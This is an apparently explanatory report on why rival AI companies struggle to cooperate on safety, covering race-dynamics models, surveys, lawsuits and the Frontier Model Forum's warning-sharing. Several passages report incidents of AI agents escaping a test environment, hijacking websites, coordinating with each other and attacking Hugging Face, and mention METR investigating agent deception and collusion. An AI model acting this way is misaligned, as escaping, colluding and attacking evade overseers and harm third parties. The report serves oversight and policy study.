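It is hard to judge between these accounts. OpenAI's silence doesn't show that it had a bad motive, since an employer may have good reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private. The researchers' explanations could be sincere and still leave out something OpenAI knows. Wang and Korbak also describe quite different conduct, so OpenAI may have been right about one person and wrong about another.

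In their letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three asked the company to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and protect open disagreement. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope". These demands concern only OpenAI, but if auditors lost access, cooperation between companies would also suffer, because rivals need a trustworthy outsider to tell them whether OpenAI is keeping its word.

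Employees could become less open with outside evaluators even if OpenAI was entirely in the right. Evaluators who spend six days in a company need employees to find records and explain them. An employee who doesn't know which answer might get him fired will probably share less than the company would have allowed. Written rules on what evaluators may see would reduce that fear and make real violations easier to prove.

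### Experts

METR has made the most detailed request for outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face incident, it called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by AI agents, as The Decoder reported. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, perhaps by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs that had rewarded it, and check whether the developer's planned remedy would address that cause.

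METR acknowledges a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. Investigators would need deep access to the company. A developer could grant it voluntarily, and several could agree to grant it after any serious incident, but a law would be more reliable when the findings are likely to embarrass the company.

Many AI experts share this distrust of AI companies. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 experts, found mainly through AI conference programmes, for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Of those at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

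The gap has at least two plausible explanations. Company researchers may be better informed, because they see safety work that outsiders don't. But they are also paid by the industry, and people who distrust it are less likely to take a job there. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, nearly four in ten company experts doubted that companies would act responsibly, a large share for people judging their own sector.

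Pew asked these questions in 2024, before the incidents and resignations of 2026. The experts trusted the government only slightly more than they trusted companies, and 53% had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. Yet 56% worried more that it would regulate too little than too much. The general public held similar views.

Experts held some of these views before the current boom. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 machine-learning researchers who had published at leading conferences. The researchers put high trust in scientific and international organisations to shape AI in the public interest, but only moderate trust in most Western technology companies. A strong majority wanted AI safety research to have higher priority and thought that institutions should review work for possible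 harms before publication. At the time, dangerous ideas spread mainly through published research. Today the leading companies keep much of their best work secret, so the comparable request is for a review before they release a model or use it internally.

### Investors and executives

In Just Capital's 2025 survey, investors and the public wanted companies to spend more than 5% of their AI budgets on safety, while most executives planned to spend between 1% and 5%.

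The executives presumably run companies that mostly buy AI, so their answers are weak evidence of what frontier developers spend. The sums would be far larger at a developer such as Anthropic, where 5% of one quarter's spending on computing and infrastructure would be almost $500 million.

It is hard to check whether a company spends a given percentage on safety, because the company can decide what counts as safety. A bank might count the cost of stopping its chatbot from giving wrong account balances. A developer might count security measures it needed anyway to protect its trade secrets. Spending more on safety also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can look at the results, or that a company will delay a model that fails its tests.

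The survey question concerns what each company should do alone. Investors could also ask competitors to adopt the same minimum, with a shared definition of safety spending, so that no company would lose money to a less careful rival. People who own shares in several AI companies have a particular reason to want this, since a disaster at one could lead to lawsuits or strict regulation for all. But investors also want growth, and someone who supports a 5% safety budget may still sell their shares in a company that postpones its best product.

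### Governments

The two most prominent United Nations appeals in late 2026 addressed countries. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged them to put "cast-iron guarantees in place" for AI safety and security. On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres called on them to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Between the two appeals, on 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement on AI.

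None of this obliges a company to do anything. A framework would become binding only if governments wrote it into a treaty or their own laws, and the countries where the leading developers are based would have to take part. Guterres cannot make the United States or China take part.

American politicians disagree about whether to legislate. In September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but said regulation might take time. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) described political resistance in Washington to the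 industry's warnings. Two weeks later the White House, which had asked for joint company action rather than a law, obtained the voluntary commitment that six companies signed.

The day after Coxon resigned, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a list of questions for OpenAI. He asked how the company had assessed the effect of Astra's new design on oversight, and why it had released a model that was harder to monitor weeks after catching its agents in a "rogue operation". He also asked when OpenAI had learned that agents were using other websites to coordinate. Researchers had suggested that OpenAI knew about the hijacking of a German website by June, before the attack on Hugging Face. If so, and if OpenAI had been required to report the hijacking, other companies might have known to watch for similar behaviour in their own agents.

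### Agreement and conflict

METR, the researchers OpenAI dismissed, most Americans in the polls and the UN Secretary-General all want independent people to check on AI companies. They would probably disagree about whom those people should answer to. An evaluator invited by a company can start quickly and see confidential material, but must worry about being invited back. A government inspector doesn't need an invitation, but governments may lack the expertise, and many of the experts in Pew's survey doubted that their own government would do the job well.

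Scrutiny also conflicts with secrecy. Some information about a model would help competitors copy it, and details of an attack could help criminals repeat it, so OpenAI has a legitimate interest in restricting what its employees share. But the same restrictions can hide a company's mistakes, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a particular restriction serves.

The demands conflict most over speed. A company can double its safety budget, invite auditors and still release its next model on schedule, so investors can support both measures without giving up much growth. Coxon's possible ban and Sanders's bill would stop the work that growth depends on, and would conflict with the Trump administration's wish to stay ahead of China. METR's proposal falls in between. It doesn't require a pause, but an investigation that takes months is much more useful if the developer waits for the result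 before training a more capable model in the same way. If only one developer waits, its competitors have those months to catch up.

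## Why is it hard for competing companies to cooperate on safety?

Developers might all prefer that everyone wait for an investigation to finish, and still not wait, because each expects to do better by going ahead. This is called a collective action problem. Askell and colleagues argued in 2019 that competition could turn AI safety into such a problem. Their argument depends on assumptions that may not hold, and there is less direct evidence than one might expect that competition has cut safety work.

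### How competition can reduce safety work

Even a company without competitors has reasons to make its products safe. Customers pay less for a dangerous product, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues think these pressures are weaker in AI than in other industries. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, just as they can't judge aviation software, so they won't pay extra for careful testing. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a bad method if a single accident could be catastrophic. The developer may misjudge the danger too, because nobody fully understands why a neural network behaves as it does.

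Much of the harm also falls on people other than the developer and its customers. If a court buys a biased tool for deciding whom to release before trial, the bias harms the defendants, not the court. If AI makes people trust online sources less, nobody can trace the damage to one company and sue it. A very large accident might cost more than the developer owns. Since the company can't lose more than that, it has little financial reason to treat an enormous disaster as worse than one that just bankrupts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same market failure, with the example of intimate images made without the subject's consent, which harm the victims at no cost to the developer.

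Competition makes this worse if being first is an advantage. The first company to release a new kind of system can win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch. If one company cuts its testing to release sooner, it becomes more likely to be first, so the others cut their testing too. They end up in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier products. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, and think it could continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

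Drug companies also profit from being first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers together keep safety in established industries above an acceptable minimum. In 2019, there was very little regulation specific to AI.

In this argument, Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way may encourage them to behave accordingly. Microsoft, for instance, called in 2018 for a law that would make companies invest in reducing the risks of facial recognition. A company might well ask for such a law if it was willing to pay for safety but didn't want to be the only one paying.

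### A game for two companies

Askell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game. Each of two companies either cooperates (keeps up its safety work) or defects (lets it drop). One company's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | a | b |
| Company defects | c | d |

Let p be the probability, in the company's own estimate, that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating is rational when its expected payoff is the higher one:

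pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

In a simple example, two companies each get 3 if both cooperate on safety and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. When the rival cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 3p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust doesn't help here, because a company that is certain its rival will cooperate still gets 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating.

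If a penalty for cheating a careful rival lowers c from 4 to 2, defecting is worth p + 1, and cooperating is the better choice when p exceeds 1/2. If a company also loses less by cooperating alone, so that b rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 1/3. A company would then cooperate even if it thought its rival was slightly more likely to cheat than not.

If the penalty applied to every careless company, whatever its rival did, d would also fall by 2, to −1. Each company would then do better by cooperating at any value of p, so the companies wouldn't need to trust each other. A law that applies to everyone can impose such a penalty, but an agreement that lapses once one side breaks it can't.

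Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. The table below starts from the game with the penalty (a = 3, b = 0, c = 2, d = 1) and changes one number at a time.

| Factor | Change | Cooperation pays if p exceeds | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p rises | 1/2, as before | Outsiders confirm that the rival does its tests |
| Shared upside | a rises to 4 | 1/3 | Customers buy more AI because the whole industry is safer |
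| Low exposure | b rises to 0.5 | 1/3 | A company that delays a release keeps most of its customers |
| Low advantage | c falls to 1 | 1/3 | A larger fine for the cheat |
| Shared downside | d falls to 0.5 | 1/3 | An accident brings harsh regulation for everyone |

High trust makes a company more likely to be above the threshold, and it is the only factor that doesn't change the threshold itself. In practice the factors affect one another. For example, a company has more reason to trust a rival if it knows the rival would pay a large fine for cheating. Askell and colleagues point out that trust can grow or shrink in cycles, as each company responds to the other's confidence or suspicion.

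Shared downside does not reliably lead companies to cooperate. In the game without a penalty, if mutual carelessness is so dangerous that d falls to −1, cooperating is the better choice only if p is *below* 1/2. A company would then be careful only if it expected its rival to be reckless, so more trust would lead to more free-riding. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their account of trust does not cover games of this type.

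A catastrophe might also hurt both companies equally, whichever of them caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a winner-takes-all race in which this loss appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect anyone's decision to wait or go ahead. This is right for a company that is sure its rival will be reckless, because the loss lowers b and d by the same amount whether or not the company holds back. But if the rival might hold back, a company's own recklessness could cause a disaster that otherwise wouldn't happen. If any defection in the original game brings both companies a loss of 2, cooperating becomes the better choice when p, the chance that the rival cooperates, is above 1/2. With a loss of 10, the threshold falls to 1/10. A large enough shared risk can therefore make companies cooperate, but only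 if each thinks the other might cooperate too.

Some evidence suggests that leading companies are in this position. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was willing to advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that (Fudenberg and Koh 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). If both meant it, a is higher than c for their companies, and they mainly lack confidence in each other. An executive risks nothing by saying this, though, as long as nobody expects the other companies to agree.

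### The number of competitors and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the most influential model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first true AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

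A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team that lowers its safety a little is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity between them, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. If μ/(en) exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. More teams or more enmity reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it because cutting corners helps less when skill matters more.

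With μ = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger in every column, and halving the enmity lowers it. (When teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a skilled team that didn't need to cut corners.)

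Surprisingly, a disaster is least likely when the teams don't know anyone's skill. If all skill levels are known, the best team always wins, but it takes only as much care as it can without losing its lead. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of the second team chooses s = 0.2 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. It would have been more careful if it hadn't known how close its rival was.

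The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, since the model leaves out almost everything about real companies. Each team chooses its level of safety once, the race has a single winner, and teams can't punish each other. The directions of the effects are more believable than their sizes, and they suggest some remedies. Teams could merge, where competition law allows it, or share the winnings so that losing matters less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to study a profit-sharing pledge of this kind.

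Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies similar ideas to the companies of 2026. Gan models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The paper assumes that racing takes them 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe, figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If one rule bound all three labs to the pace that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the probability would be about 4%. The result is the comparison between the two cases, and it changes with the assumptions.

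Gan's comparisons of different kinds of restraint are more useful. If one lab alone adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only some of the benefit. If every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety research, up from 5%, but can still go as fast as it likes, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. The White House commitment of September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in this model it wouldn't slow the race. It could still reduce the risk if its audits led companies to do more safety work.

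### When secrecy hurts

The effect of openness depends on what companies disclose. A company that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, but if it learns the rival has stopped, it can stop too without falling behind. This is why Armstrong and colleagues' result on information only seems to contradict Askell and colleagues' recommendation of more openness. The teams in the 2013 model decide only once, so they can't respond to each other's restraint.

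In two recent models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, companies can respond to each other's choices. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms develop a technology until each decides to stop for good, and further development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit, each firm continues whatever the other does. If the risk is high, each prefers to stop as long as the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival may be a fanatic who never stops. If the firms trust each other very little, they race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

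More transparency doesn't always help. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may wait. At moderate levels of trust, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an arrangement in which both would have stopped at once, although very fast monitoring restores it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause while safety research catches up and then start again. The companies race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster, and harder when progress is hidden, because a company that can conceal its best model until release can build a long lead before anyone reacts. This is a realistic worry, since OpenAI's rivals could not simply look up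 what its unreleased agents were able to do in July 2026.

In these models, firms hold back out of self-interest, without a law or a contract. But each model has only two firms, and whether they race depends on how dangerous the technology is. Experts disagree about the danger, and the companies presumably do too. If one company thinks the danger is high and another thinks it is low, the second may race even though the first would prefer to stop.

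### Promises and penalties

Companies could also promise each other to be careful. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) examined when such promises work. In their model, two developers race for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely. Safe work is slower and costs more, but unsafe work may cause an accident that wipes out the developer's gains. Before the race, the developers can agree to work safely. If one breaks the agreement, the other can punish it by slowing it down, but doing so also slows the punisher.

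Han and colleagues simulated many such races, in which developers tended to copy whatever strategy had earned the most. When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers choose safety without any agreement if the chance of an accident is above about 78%. Below about 33%, the developers as a group do better by taking the risk. Between these figures, they would all gain from safety but tend not to choose it, and the agreements help. In the lower part of this range, the most successful developers sign an agreement, keep it and punish those who break it. But if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive by signing and then ignoring the agreement.

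The model's results are encouraging for voluntary agreements, but the agreements in it carry penalties that most real AI promises lack. Han and colleagues suggest that a company that breaks an agreement could lose its public reputation. That would probably hurt less than the loss of speed in the model, especially if customers care mostly about how well a product works. An outside institution could punish violators instead, and in the simulations this worked about as well.

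The model also understates the harm of risk-taking because it counts only the developers' losses. In the earlier model it builds on, *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls on the developer who took it. When Han and colleagues describe risk-taking as collectively better if the chance of an accident is below 33%, they mean better for the developers, who either win the prize or lose it. The calculation leaves out other people an accident might injure, who would judge a 30% chance of one quite differently.

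### Assumptions that may be wrong

A race to the bottom requires an advantage to being first, which may be weak in AI. A company that comes second can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite management research finding that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. OpenAI had a large lead in public attention after it released ChatGPT, but Anthropic later overtook it in business accounts, according to Okta's figures.

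But when customers can switch easily, a company gains less from being first and loses customers quickly if it falls behind. Askell and colleagues call this a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay ahead and there is no finish line. Their argument still applies if leading the race brings at least a moderate advantage. It applies most strongly when the leaders are close together, as the largest American developers appear to be.

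Cooperation also comes in degrees. A company can test for six months, six weeks or six days, and reasonable people may disagree about which of these counts as defecting. A company may also cut testing too much because it underestimated a danger. Rivals may mistake that error for a deliberate breach, or miss a real breach because the agreement was vague. A simple game with two choices can't represent any of this. Clear minimum standards would make real companies behave a little more like the companies in the game.

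Repeated dealings are a reason for optimism, because they let companies reward good behaviour and retaliate against bad. Political scientists have found that a little forgiveness helps in repeated games, since it stops one misunderstanding from ending cooperation permanently. AI developers release new models every few months, so they have many chances to build trust this way. Those chances disappear if one company expects to get so far ahead that it will never need its rivals' cooperation again. Askell and colleagues think that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single-round game, and several companies now expect such progress.

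### How people behave in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a race of this kind in pairs. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more money immediately. Unsafe choices added to the player's own risk of a setback at the end. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

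The highest possible risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the risk was higher, but found no difference between 60% and 90%. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Neither planned test found the expected effect, so the more interesting results come from analyses the researchers chose afterwards.

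The opponent's behaviour mattered most across 2,888 decisions by 338 players. An unsafe move by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose the unsafe option in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead. This result, which gave the paper its title, is less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis.

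The experiment supports the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another. It also suggests that warning companies about larger risks may do less to make them careful than showing them that their rivals are careful. But the players had no safety staff to object, and their risky choices endangered only their own winnings. A company's board might be more cautious, or less cautious if most of the harm would fall on strangers.

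### Evidence from the companies

In its charter, OpenAI expresses concern that competition in the last stages before AGI might leave developers too little time to take precautions, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes.

In the best-known case, the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models (summarised in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers had been given six months for GPT-4. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the new model was o3, and sources said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one tester calling the change "reckless"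 and reports that some researchers believed the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as the creation of biological weapons.

Askell and colleagues had predicted this mechanism. Eight sources are a good number, but they were anonymous, and all three of these articles rely on the same newspaper report. A shorter test isn't always worse, since a company may have better tools and more experience than two years before. But better tools don't explain why the testers also complained of fewer resources and less thorough work.

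Florida's attorney general makes a more specific accusation in a lawsuit of 1 June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state claims that OpenAI rushed the launch of its model GPT-4o to beat Google, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If the state can prove this, it will be the clearest example so far of a company shortening its safety work because of a rival's plans. The claims are unproven for now, and the state has reason to describe the launch in the worst light because it wants to win.

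California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The lawsuit is weaker evidence about competition, because a company might hurry to grow even without a rival, and the alleged failures could also come from ordinary carelessness.

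In other cases, companies have been cautious despite competition. In 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages because of safety and security concerns, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington took a similar approach with their own models. Much less money was at stake then. The six months of testing for GPT-4 are a better example because GPT-4 was a valuable product. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after their agents had escaped. Neither took the opportunity to continue while the other made repairs, although pausing an internal test costs less than delaying a product.

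Companies also have a selfish reason to be careful, which tends to get too little weight in the race models. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, expected developers to want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the 1979 American nuclear accident, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. One company's accident could bring strict rules for all of them, which is the shared downside in the two-company game, so each company has a reason to worry about its rivals' safety as well as its own.

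Most of the evidence of harm from competition concerns OpenAI. It has had more press coverage, lawsuits and disaffected employees than its rivals, so its record may look worse partly because people know more about it. Nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested o3 if Google and Meta had not been close behind. Researchers could better estimate the effect of competition by comparing how long companies test a model just after a rival's release with how long they test at other times, but companies would need to publish when each round of testing began and ended.

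## What have rival AI companies done together?

The largest American developers work together on safety even though they compete. Six of them pass each other warnings through a non-profit they fund, two have tested each other's models, and researchers from several have written papers together. Outsiders can check some of this work far better than the rest, and the most regular cooperation is the hardest for them to check.

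### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the dates in the Forum's *Publications*. Those six were still the only members in June 2026. No Chinese company is a member, and neither is SpaceXAI, although it is among the top five American developers by computing power.

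The Frontier Model Forum has three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing science and independent research, and helping companies and governments share information. It has the US tax status of a trade association. Meserole (2026), the Forum's director, told a US House subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the Forum has a policy against lobbying. By then the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and to evaluations. That is little by the industry's standards, since Anthropic alone spent about as much on computing and infrastructure every two and a quarter hours in the third quarter of 2026.

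The Forum's publications are the easiest part of its work to check. By the end of July 2026 it had published 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, mostly on how to test models for dangerous abilities and how to keep them secure. About a third of the briefs deal with biological risks. The publications aren't binding on members, but they give competitors a common vocabulary, which is useful when two companies both say they have tested a model "for biosecurity" but mean different things.

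### How a warning passes between companies

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks. The Forum, the companies' experts and their lawyers had spent about a year agreeing on its scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum tried the idea out on material that members were publishing anyway. Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, and OpenAI published reports on threats it had detected. The Forum helped notify the researchers at other companies who worked on the same problems, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

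The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to break into a model or manipulate it. A company might describe who is behind an attack, how they work and what traces they leave.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, hacking, or acting without human direction.

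A company probably gives up most when it shares the third kind. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, so reporting one reveals little that a competitor could sell. But when a company reports that an unreleased model has become very good at hacking, competitors also learn how far ahead that company is. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that knew how far ahead their competitors were took more risks.

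The agreement therefore limits what recipients may do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including detecting attacks, improving safeguards, designing safety tests and training a model to close a known safety gap. All nine concern safety or security, so a company may not use a warning to build a better product. This must be hard to enforce, because a researcher who has learned what a rival's model can do will still know it when she plans her next experiment.

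The Forum describes only in outline how companies share a warning. Suppose testers at one company find a prompt that gets their model to give dangerous instructions in biology. The agreement is voluntary, so the company first decides whether to tell anyone. If it decides to, and the flaw fits one of the three categories, it can send the prompt and examples of the model's answers through the Forum's confidential channel, which has legal and technical safeguards to protect trade secrets and prevent breaches of competition law. The Forum tries to reach the teams at other companies that build defences against that danger. Those teams can try the prompt on their own models and, if it works, block it or generate similar prompts and train the model to refuse them.

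In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. Members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which the Forum said had helped them make their systems safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a scientist or an attacker might ask. The report doesn't state how many warnings were shared or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed. It also doesn't break down contributions by company, so one member may have supplied most of the material while others were free-riding.

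The Forum also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May 2026, and its publications through the end of July don't announce that any outside company had joined. While outsiders are not included, a jailbreak that all six members have fixed may still work elsewhere. But each additional company could leak a sensitive warning, and the members may trust a newcomer less than they trust each other.

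Nearly all the evidence about this channel comes from the Forum, which its members fund. What it has reported is probably true, since many employees at six competing companies would know if it were false. But an outsider can't tell whether members exchange five warnings a year or five hundred, or whether they would have found most of the flaws without help. Without helping attackers much, the Forum could publish yearly totals, the typical time members take to fix a flaw, and a few old examples that are no longer dangerous.

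### Warnings to rivals and reports to governments

A company that warns its competitors has not thereby told the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes sharing information from reporting an incident, and the two differ in most respects:

| | Warning to other companies | Incident report to a government |
|---|---|---|
| When | At any time, preferably before harm occurs | After an event that meets a set definition |
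| Who receives it | Other developers, who send warnings in return | An official body, which usually sends nothing back |
| Why a company does it | By choice, because it benefits from others' warnings | Usually because a law or an order requires it |
| Main purpose | Better defences | Government oversight |

The Forum thinks near misses and early warning signs should mostly be shared voluntarily. It wants governments to define reportable incidents narrowly, with advice from the companies that would have to report them, and to allow enough time for proper analysis. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem automatically obliges them to tell a regulator.

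That last point is a good one, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports, and they benefit from narrow definitions. If companies don't report near misses, a government can't notice that one company has had five in a year. Competitors might notice, but they have no power to act.

If OpenAI did know about the hijacked German website by June 2026, it could have warned the Forum's other members, because the agreement lists autonomous behaviour by models as a capability of concern. But the agreement, as the Forum describes it, did not require OpenAI to warn them. Its categories also fit attacks by outsiders better than accidents inside a company. A developer would find it much more embarrassing to report that its own agents had escaped than to report a new jailbreak, so companies may be least likely to share the most valuable warnings when sharing is voluntary.

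### Cooperation against copying

Since at least April 2026, three members have used the Forum for a purpose closer to their commercial interests, which is to stop other companies from copying their models by distillation. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". A small student acquires much of a large teacher's ability at a much lower cost. Companies often distill their own models, for example to make a version small enough to run on a phone.

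Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls distillation "adversarial" when someone copies a model covertly and often against its developer's terms of use. They might ask the model thousands of hard science questions, get it to write out its reasoning, and train another model on the questions, reasoning and answers. Or they might ask the original model to correct the new model's reasoning, or to grade answers and explain the grades.

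On 6 April Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. Working together makes sense because a copier who loses an account at one company can open another at a rival. On 23 April the White House said it would promote wider information sharing among American developers and help them detect unauthorised copying, according to Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026).

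On safety, the companies argue that a copier gets the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards. A student model trained on the teacher's best programming work may become good at hacking without learning to refuse criminals' requests. If the copier then releases the student as an open-weight model, anyone can use it, and no company can cut off their access. Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure America's critical infrastructure would fail unless something was also done about adversarial distillation.

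The commercial argument is that copying lets competitors offer similar models at lower prices. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* presents the joint effort as a defence of the companies' commercial advantage, and reports that OpenAI had warned the US administration about lost revenue. Pinterest and Airbnb had already experimented with Chinese models, partly because those models cost less to run.

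The effort probably serves both safety and commercial interests, but commercial interests explain its form better. If the companies cared only about safety, they would mainly want to know whether the copied model had adequate safeguards. Instead, they look for violations of their terms of service, which copying involves whether or not the copier adds safeguards. The companies also have little reason to cheat each other in this effort, because every member gains when a copier fails and none has to delay a product.

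Still, preventing copying could have a substantial safety benefit. If copying is part of why open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones in hacking skills, preventing it would give defenders more time to fix their systems before anyone could download the same abilities. It is unclear how much copying contributes, since Chinese developers also have capable researchers and their own methods. They can also leave safeguards out of a model they trained without copying.

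Blocking copiers can also harm other people. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that every method on its list has innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect. A university researcher who collects thousands of explanations from a model to study whether they are honest may look like a copier, and if companies share their suspicions, several might block her at once. Customers could lose cheaper products. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, questions the common assumption that distillation is a form of theft.

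### Testing each other's models

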